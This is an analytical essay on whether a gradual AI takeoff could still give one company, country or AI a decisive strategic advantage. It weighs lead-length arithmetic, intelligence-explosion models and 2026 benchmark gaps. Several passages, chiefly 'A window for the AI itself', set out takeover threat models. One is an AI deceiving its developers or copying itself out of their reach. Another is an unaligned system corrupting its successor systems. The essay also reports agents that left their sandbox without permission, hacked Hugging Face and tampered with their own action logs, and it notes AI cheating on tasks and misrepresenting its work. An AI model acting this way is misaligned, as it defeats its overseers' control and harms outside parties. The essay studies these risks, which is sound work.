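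The American government can, however, control advanced AI chips much better than Britain could control looms, though some chips still get smuggled. A competent mechanic could build a spinning jenny, the simplest of the new spinning machines, from wood and a little metal. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that chipmaking equipment contains thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries, and that even foreign firms now take great care to obey American export rules.

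Britain's experience suggests that what is most worth controlling can change during a transition. At first individual artisans held the most valuable knowledge, then small teams of specialists did, and later much of it was built into machine tools. British policy was slow to adjust. Controls on AI chips could go out of date in the same way if better algorithms let a rival achieve as much with far fewer chips.

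The biggest difference from an AI takeoff is that people had to invent each improvement to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Maudslay's precision tools made it easier to build other machines accurately, but they did not design those machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. It also estimates that if AI systems came to contribute as much research as people do, and recent trends continued, their contribution would grow at least 25-fold a year. Running models more efficiently would account for a factor of ten, and having more chips for a factor of 2.5.

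Without that kind of feedback, a lead in one industry often did not carry over to the next. William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but German companies dominated the dye industry within a few decades. Such feedback could make a lead compound, as supporters of the dominance doctrine expect. Kokotajlo thinks AI projects leak less than whole economies do, and he uses the history of the period to argue that a leader could still gain a decisive lead.

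## Can one actor still pull decisively ahead when progress is gradual?

Gradual progress limits how much better each AI system is than the one before it, but not how far one actor can get ahead of another. A company could build every generation in order and still be several generations ahead of its rivals when it reaches a dangerous one. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that this could well happen. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He later found a serious mistake in his argument, and his correction gives a better explanation of when a lead lasts.

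He thought a misaligned AI inside the leading project might conquer the world, but he did not expect a company's managers to do so. A project with a safe AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, which would be close to a pivotal act.

### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo applied chess's Elo rating system to states at war. In that system, a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. In one of his examples, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer designs overtook those steamships a decade or so later. On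 this view, the great powers kept each other in check because none of them got thirty years ahead of the others.

He then rescaled the thirty years for faster progress. If progress is ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as thirty did. At a hundred times the speed, the same change takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

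The leader also has to keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo described a simple model in which each project can use all public ideas plus its own private ones. The project with the most private ideas can use the most ideas overall, so it finds new ones fastest and pulls further ahead of the second-best project. This holds even if the rest of the world combined finds far more ideas, because the leader can use most of those too.

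He doubted that leaks would speed up tenfold along with the technology, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also didn't expect investors to insist on quick profits. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company.

In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, but he began with a range of 10 to 100 times. At those speeds, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and only part of that range reaches his thirty-year threshold.

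### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how many times output doubles during it. If output doubles every *D* years, an actor that is *L* years ahead of an otherwise identical rival produces 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much.

| Output doubles every | Value of a twelve-month lead | Lead needed to produce ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years (3% growth) | 3% more output | 78 years |
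| 4 years | 19% more | 13 years |
| 1 year | twice as much | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | about 4,000 times as much | 3.3 months |

Christiano replies that if the economy doubled every year, a one-year lead would be about as hard to get as a 23-year lead is now. Rivals would make as much progress in that year as they now make in about 23, and would have just as many chances to copy the leader, hire its staff or find the same ideas themselves.

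This reply works only if catching up accelerates as much as everything else. Research probably would speed up that much if the rivals also have AI researchers, but recruiting a spy, agreeing on a treaty or building a chip factory might not. Kokotajlo thought this difference made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods, but he was unsure whether it was large enough to matter.

The leader's initial size also matters. One reader objected that Kokotajlo's thirty years came from great powers, which already made up a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. AI companies have grown since then, but Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter is still only roughly one part in 3,000 of world output, which leaves eleven or twelve doublings.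 Kokotajlo replied to the objection that Cortés had commanded less than one part in 100,000 of Mexico's resources. His example shows that a small force can sometimes take over a large state without outgrowing it first, though Cortés also had many local allies.

### The step that failed

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a leader has a reasonable chance of keeping a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

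Suppose everyone finds 12 ideas a year, and the leader has 36 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need three years to reach its current position. If everyone then starts finding 120 ideas a year, those 36 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 360 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo thought dominance would require a three-year lead at ten times the old pace, and the leader in this example has about a tenth of that.

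He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. Real projects also use public ideas. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself, it is like a front car that gets 90% of its acceleration from a strong wind, which pushes the other car just as hard. Its lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

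Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Christiano made nearly the same point when he told a commenter that there is "a strong automatic force" against a decisive advantage to the extent that many actors share in the progress.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if somebody had it at the right time, and that such leads are common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo suspected that they had been talking past each other,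 because he was imagining a company that takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AI has taken over the company.

The correction makes secrecy more important than Kokotajlo's first version did. If the leading projects all stop publishing and nobody steals from them, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead while progress speeds up. A one-year lead could then grow from a 3% advantage to a factor of two or more, even if the leader does nothing better than its rivals.

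### Trade, theft and coalitions

Christiano doubted that such secrecy would help the leader. Companies let others use their inventions in exchange for money, which they can spend on inventing more. A leader that refuses to sell has less to spend on computing power and on other people's technology, so it falls behind competitors who trade. Rich backers could cover the losses only briefly in a booming economy. If world output doubles every year and a backer's fortune stays the same, after three years its share of the world's wealth is an eighth of what it was. Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but pointed out that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the whole booming economy.

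A company can also sell the use of an AI without explaining how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies already earn much of their money this way. Secrecy protects them only partly, because rivals can train their own models on the answers. Even announcing a model can help rivals build their own. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

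Stealing the leader's code may help a rival less when time is short. One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that the rival might need more than 0.3 years to learn to use the code as well as the people who wrote it. Another reader expected AI to speed up this learning too. Even if the rival can only run the leader's current model, it could be able to defend itself for the next few months.

Rivals could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought a coalition would struggle to keep its research secret, because every additional member is another possible leak, while a single company has far fewer people to watch. A coalition could cut the leader off only with something like a worldwide embargo. He also observed that the second to tenth strongest states could usually defeat the strongest one together, but rarely try. They have tried when the threat was severe enough, as with Napoleon and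 the Axis powers. But those coalitions took years to win, and an AI leader might not give its opponents that much time.

Finally, an advantage depends on its surroundings. A commenter argued that the German army of 1939, moved to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not supply enough. Kokotajlo thought it would have conquered western Europe first and reorganised its industry within a year or two. The commenter also mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States failed politically even though its opponents' serious weapons mostly dated from the 1980s or earlier. An AI company that depends on rented chips has a supply problem like the displaced army's.

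### Routes that need only one advantage

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala argued that an AI might dominate through a modest edge in one crucial ability, such as biological warfare, if attack is easier than defence in that field. Defenders would have to stop every attack. The AI would then not need to be decades ahead, and it would hardly matter how smoothly general intelligence rises.

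Sotala also gave reasons an AI might hold back. If it destroys civilisation while it still depends on power stations run by people, it destroys itself too, so it needs some ability to rebuild. Vadim Kosoy noted in a comment that this protection weakens as people automate more of the infrastructure. An AI that cares about people now alive also has to avoid killing them, so it needs subtler methods and greater ability than one that does not.

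The same reasoning applies to human actors, including anyone planning a pivotal act. Someone who wants to stop dangerous AI and leave the world intact needs a much larger advantage than someone willing to wreck it. In a gradual takeoff, people may therefore be able to cause great destruction well before they can carry out a careful intervention.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists another route, in which people automate more and more tasks until AI systems run large parts of society. These systems would gain their advantage without any attack, much as in gradual disempowerment, and might stop being docile only afterwards.

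Competition between actors of similar strength may also make one of them attack sooner. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) considers two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Each knows that the other might move first, so each may act while its chances are still poor. For such cases, Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but not necessarily enough to rule afterwards. Disastrous attempts could therefore happen even if a balance of power prevents anyone from winning.

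### Could one country outgrow the rest?

An actor might also gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, a route Tom Davidson examines in the Forethought essay. Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But Davidson thinks that if AI and robots could do all work, the feedback loop behind forecasts of explosive growth would make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

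His illustration uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. This makes the growth rate proportional to output. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and grows at 10% a year, while another starts with 1 and grows at 5%. The larger country's output is three times the smaller one's after five years and eleven times after nine. About five weeks before the end of the tenth year, it is a hundred times as large. The larger country's output becomes infinite at ten years, so the equation can hold only for a while. The smaller country stays exactly ten years behind, like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp.

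Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest this way. Davidson finds it plausible that a country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would reach about 73%. But Britain started from a very small share, and other countries may react sooner to a leader that already produces a quarter of world output.

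Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. A country that is behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. For example, an American AI might teach a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many of these profitable sales.

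He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output, is the most likely to try. Such a bloc could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But its members would have to trust each other, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

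A company has a much harder task. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and nine months before anyone catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its stock every month to overtake it, since nine doublings multiply the stock by 512. He expected the stock to double in about a year when AI first becomes able to do all work. He later thought the company's chances were better, because its AI might improve a great deal before rivals caught up, but he would still bet against it.

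In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought a company with a six-month lead might outgrow everyone else by selling ordinary products for cash and keeping its new industrial machinery to itself. Davidson replied that even a very capable AI would need many months to replicate ASML's chipmaking machines, partly because the know-how is in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objected that wealth does not give a country control over nuclear powers. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will there. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, though he expected a large enough technological lead to overcome nuclear deterrence eventually.

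### How large the gap was in 2026

Open-weight models give a rough measure of leads, because anyone can test them and they include the best-known Chinese systems. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

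Other measures mostly give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, and estimates six to seven months for cyber capability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may better reflect the real gap, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

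Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The lead is therefore about 0.8 of a doubling, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months.

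These gaps are between leading American companies and their followers. The leaders seem closer to each other, at least on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so a single company's lead over its nearest rival is probably smaller than the American lead over China. Today, neither lead is nearly long enough for Kokotajlo's argument to work. Raschka's 93 days would equal a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution only if progress were nearly 120 times as fast as it was then. By Kokotajlo's own correction, the 93 days would tend to shrink as progress sped up to that rate.

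Leading developers may find ways to keep rivals from catching up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed laboratories can dominate open-weight models in at least one technical area, possibly by training directly on feedback from users. With this method, a company with more users would get more data, which rivals could not copy from a published paper.

Companies can also lengthen their leads by releasing less. As Raschka points out, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic held its best model back for six months while Moonshot released everything immediately, the real gap would be nine months when the measured gap was three. At the pace Mozilla estimates for closed models, the private model could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight one. That would be a large commercial advantage, and perhaps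 a dangerous one in cyberattack, but far from enough to overpower a major state.

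## Could a slow takeoff turn sudden, and would that reopen a window?

AI progress can be gradual for years and then speed up sharply, without a jump at any point. This could happen if AI takes over the research that produces better AI, because each improvement would then shorten the wait for the next. Several years' worth of progress might fit into the last few months of such a takeoff. A three-month lead, which matters little at today's pace, could then matter a great deal.

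Someone can expect a slow takeoff to turn sudden and still accept the case for gradual progress. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of informal notes on the idea, quotes a comment that continuous takeoff is a claim about what happens before a fast takeoff would begin. It also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who thinks a fast takeoff would probably start in a world already far along a slow one. He finds it extremely implausible that people would face high-level AI without first having weaker AI that a clever, well-funded group could use decisively. If he is right, someone might have had a chance to act before the sudden phase started.

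### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The usual model of this process comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software, which includes algorithms, training data and code but not chips. If *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour, the software improves at the rate

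d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

The number *λ* measures the returns to scale on research labour. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but *λ* is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, and the growth rate falls toward zero. An acceleration driven by software alone, with no additional chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

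In an invented example, *λ* is 1 and *r* is 2, so *β* is 0.5, and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. A rival goes through the same steps three months later. If software had been doubling every six months until then, the rival starts behind by a factor of about 1.4.

| Doublings the leader has completed | Time since the start | Length of the latest doubling | How far behind the rival is |
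| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 13 months | 3 months | 2-fold |
| 5 | 17 months | 6 to 7 weeks | 3.3-fold |
| 8 | 19 months | 16 days | 11-fold |
| 10 | 20 months | 8 days | 32-fold |

Slightly weaker AI still precedes stronger AI at every step. But when the leader completes its tenth doubling, the world's best software was half as good only eight days earlier, which leaves hardly any time to deploy the weaker version. Like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp, the rival is never more than three months behind, but it falls further behind in capability because those three months come to contain five doublings instead of half of one.

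In the equation, the software becomes infinitely good shortly after the twentieth month, so the equation must fail before then. The disagreement is over how much acceleration happens before it fails.

### Software, chips and factories

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help build the factories that make them. They expect the software loop to be automated first and to have the shortest delays, since it requires only training new models. Chip production would probably come last, because building a new factory takes much longer.

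If the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, the software and chip design loops together might be strong enough, and if they aren't, all three loops together might be. The later loops depend on more companies in more countries, so Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in all three to spread power widely and one in software alone to concentrate it in a single company or country. The software loop therefore matters most to whether a single actor gets a moment for decisive action.

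### How large is *r*?

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1.

With the averages of these estimates, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. By then, a rival three months behind would trail by a factor of about 14, so the gap widens even without the more extreme numbers in the illustration.

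Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a median of 1.2 through a longer series of adjustments. They start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find easy improvements. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they assume that returns get worse as software approaches its limits.

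Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate is only weak evidence that progress would accelerate at all. Davidson and Houlden accept a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

They also expect a large initial speed-up when AI first takes over the research. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. So even if *r* were slightly below 1, progress could be very fast for a while before it slowed.

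Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. It took OpenAI roughly three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to o3. They think progress over a year could easily average three times its past speed, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major new approach to AI.

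Estimates of *r* from historical data could be too high or too low. AI companies were adding chips quickly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting those would make it higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which is a rough measure at best.

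### What could slow the acceleration

The most serious obstacle may be the computing power needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments took most of the rest. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would each have very few for testing ideas.

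How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are good enough. The limited evidence suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and better research might let them predict more. Some ideas, however, help much more at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train on many chips but relatively small gains when they train on few. If the number of chips stayed fixed, researchers could run out of improvements that work at that scale.

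Training time is another obstacle. A large training run can take three months or more, and in the illustration every doubling after the third is shorter than that. To keep up the pace, a company would need much shorter training runs or ways to keep improving a model after training, such as fine-tuning or better software around the model. It is unclear how far either can go.

Long training runs could also make progress less smooth. Suppose the company in the illustration can use its improvements only when it finishes a new model, every three months. It would then pass the tenth doubling with its tenth model, after 30 months instead of 20. The first model would be about 1.3 times as good as its predecessor, but the tenth would be about 18 times as good as the ninth. A rival one model behind would therefore be behind by a factor of about 18, and nobody would have used anything in between.

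*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why both effects occur. Capability can reach infinity on a particular date, as the simple equation implies, only if the generation time, meaning the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, falls rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, because each generation can add more than the last. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power. Gradual improvement inside the company would then look much like a series of jumps to everyone else, and people would not get to use slightly weaker AI first, as Christiano expects, at the stage when doing so matters most.

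A third obstacle is research that AI still does badly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a growth spurt that soon stops. If training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that part free only halves the total cost. Progress is rapid until that part is cheap, and then depends on people improving the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar limit when some research tasks remain for humans. Research capacity can then grow only as fast as AI gets cheaper to run or as the share of those tasks shrinks, whichever is slower. That growth still has to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

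### How much AI research AI did in 2026

AI did a quickly growing share of AI research in 2026, but it was still weak at some of the hardest parts. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that Claude completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is less reliable than an outside measurement would be. By May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, so AI can evidently write most of the code without doing most of the research.

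AI does some research tasks better than people and fails at others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat human researchers who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but that the models solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and models that score well on benchmarks do not always make real work more productive.

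These results suggest that AI research is easiest to automate where success is easy to measure. A company could then speed up much of its work without starting an intelligence explosion, because the work still done by humans would slow the rest. Chan and colleagues note that no data exist on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate, using Epoch AI's index of general capability, whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Gaining one point on the index takes algorithms roughly 15% more efficient, and in recent years research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate. The feedback is therefore strong enough if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

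The actual productivity gain was probably less than 15% per point. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true gain per point even lower. But they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over the whole period may understate what the newest models contribute.

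Researchers also disagree about what the fourfold figure would mean if it were right. Anthropic estimated that its researchers would need about ten times the observed gain to double the overall pace of progress. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed this in April 2026. Its author guessed that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a company could be much closer to a sharp acceleration than Anthropic's estimate suggests.

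Better algorithms already greatly reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that improvements to the main training run alone cut it to a third each year, and another that all improvements together cut it to a tenth. This supports the idea that software can advance AI a long way without ever-larger training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues also count the need for computing power among the best reasons to doubt an acceleration, because new algorithms may need larger training runs to produce their gains and additional researchers may need more chips for experiments.

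AI progress has already accelerated at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. So a new training method can clearly speed up progress even when AI has not taken over the research.

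The evidence suggests that no software intelligence explosion had begun by late 2026, but it gives little assurance that one won't begin in the next few years. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips multiplied by better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would not necessarily cause an explosion, so the two forecasts disagree less than they appear to.

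### Would the leader become powerful enough?

A late acceleration could give one actor far more power than a lead does in 2026. Suppose the leader in the illustration has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, close to the share OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and everyone else is three months behind. At the start, the others combined can do more than six times as much AI work as the leader. By the tenth doubling, the leader can do about three and a half times as much as the others combined.

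This would reverse the result of Christiano's argument, in which rivals always have tools nearly as strong as the leader's. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain each other only if none of them becomes far better than the rest at planning and acting. They think a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Ord also expects faster self-improvement to make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, because a rival only months behind would then be much further behind in capability.

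But more AI work does not automatically bring more power over other people. An AI that improves quickly at optimising algorithms might improve slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It would mostly affect fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A leader with these abilities might become overwhelmingly good at breaking into computer systems but remain ordinary at running a government or an army.

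Physical equipment would also lag behind. The last five doublings in the illustration take three months, and nobody could design, build and deploy a new generation of weapons that quickly with today's factories. The leader would have to rely on software, persuasion and existing machines. Nuclear weapons would probably still protect the states that have them, unless the leader found a way to disable those weapons.

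A slow-then-sudden takeoff does favour a decisive act in one respect, because the world would have had years to adapt to weaker AI but only weeks for the newest systems. A plan made shortly before the acceleration could still be roughly up to date when the leader became strong enough to carry it out.

The advantage would also be temporary. If the leader's software reached a limit after the tenth doubling, the rival would catch up three months later. The leader would have to act before then or use the time to prevent that.

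### Would anyone recognise the moment?

People outside a company might not know that an acceleration had begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws and codes either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what companies must report.

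Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measurements that could help, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence. In October 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. But a single assessment could be out of date within weeks if progress accelerated as in the illustration.

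Secrecy helps a company that wants to act without interference. But when its rivals are secretive too, the company may find it harder to recognize a chance to act, because it can't see their internal models and so doesn't know how large its lead is. It might be 32-fold ahead of the best public model but only twofold ahead of a competitor's secret one.

Even a company's own data can be ambiguous about how much progress has sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examines scores that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. The model appeared to score about 161 on the capability index in April, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of this size had previously taken about six months. Progress became more than four times as fast if the new trend is fitted from Opus 4.6, but less than twice as fast if it is fitted from the model before it,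 Opus 4.5.

The jump also had ordinary explanations. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, so progress might not continue at that pace. Anthropic might also have optimised its models more for its internal tests than for the outside ones. Someone at the company deciding in April whether an intelligence explosion had started would have had two data points and several plausible explanations. Waiting a few more months would have settled the question, but in a real explosion the chance to act decisively could fall within those months.

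### Would people have enough time to decide?

In the illustration, the leader's advantage grows slowly at first and then very fast. It takes 13 months to go from 1.4-fold to twofold and another six to reach tenfold. If the acceleration continues for about two more doublings after the tenth doubling, the advantage then goes from tenfold to a hundredfold in 32 days. Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive, but if the threshold is between tenfold and a hundredfold, the leader would cross it within about a month of reaching tenfold.

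A month is longer than the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted, but President Kennedy's advisers were considering forces they already had and knew roughly what those forces could do. A company's managers would be considering systems only a few days old, which they would need to test and decide whether to trust. They would also need to work out what rivals could do in response and agree on an action that nobody had taken before. They might want to consult a government too, which would take more time. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them when evidence appears.

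Preparing in advance would help a leader too, but it could provoke an early attack from a rival that expects to be helpless in a few months. The AIs in Sotala's example are in a similar position, since each fears the other will move first. The most dangerous period could therefore come before anyone has a decisive advantage. A leader might also prefer to spend the time on defences and safety research, which require less certainty than trying to stop every rival.

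### A window for the AI itself

An AI that does the research would have less trouble than people in recognizing what was happening and finding time to act. It would know about each improvement as soon as it happened, unless its developers deliberately hid it. If it thought 30 times as fast as a person, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the eight days of the tenth doubling would give it the equivalent of eight months to think. It could test its own abilities directly, while its developers would have to rely on what it showed them.

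Such an AI would still need the power to act. People could switch off the chips it ran on, so it would have to deceive them, persuade them or copy itself somewhere they did not control. Less capable systems have already done some of this. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to do in isolation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is far from a world takeover, but it shows that agents can coordinate against their developers' restrictions.

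An AI with its own aims might not need to act during the explosion. Ord points out that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. It would only have to be in charge of the research at the right time, perhaps well before any AI was strong enough to overpower anyone. The leader's staff might then believe they had a decisive advantage when they were depending on AI systems that served some other purpose.

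This makes the window much less useful to a careful human actor than the size of the lead suggests. During the last few doublings, people could not check most of the research, and an AI might be the only one able to judge whether the company was strong enough to act. The company could slow down to check for itself, but a rival three months behind would meanwhile narrow the gap in capability. It could also let the AI decide when to act, but whether the AI's decision was good for anyone else would depend on safety work the company had done before the acceleration began.

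## Would decisive power lie with states and not AI companies?

Every AI company operates on some state's territory. Soldiers can reach its data centres, officials can cut off their electricity, police can arrest its managers, and export authorities can stop it from selling to foreigners. A company could ignore all this only if its AI could already defeat the state, and a gradual takeoff gives the state years before that becomes possible.

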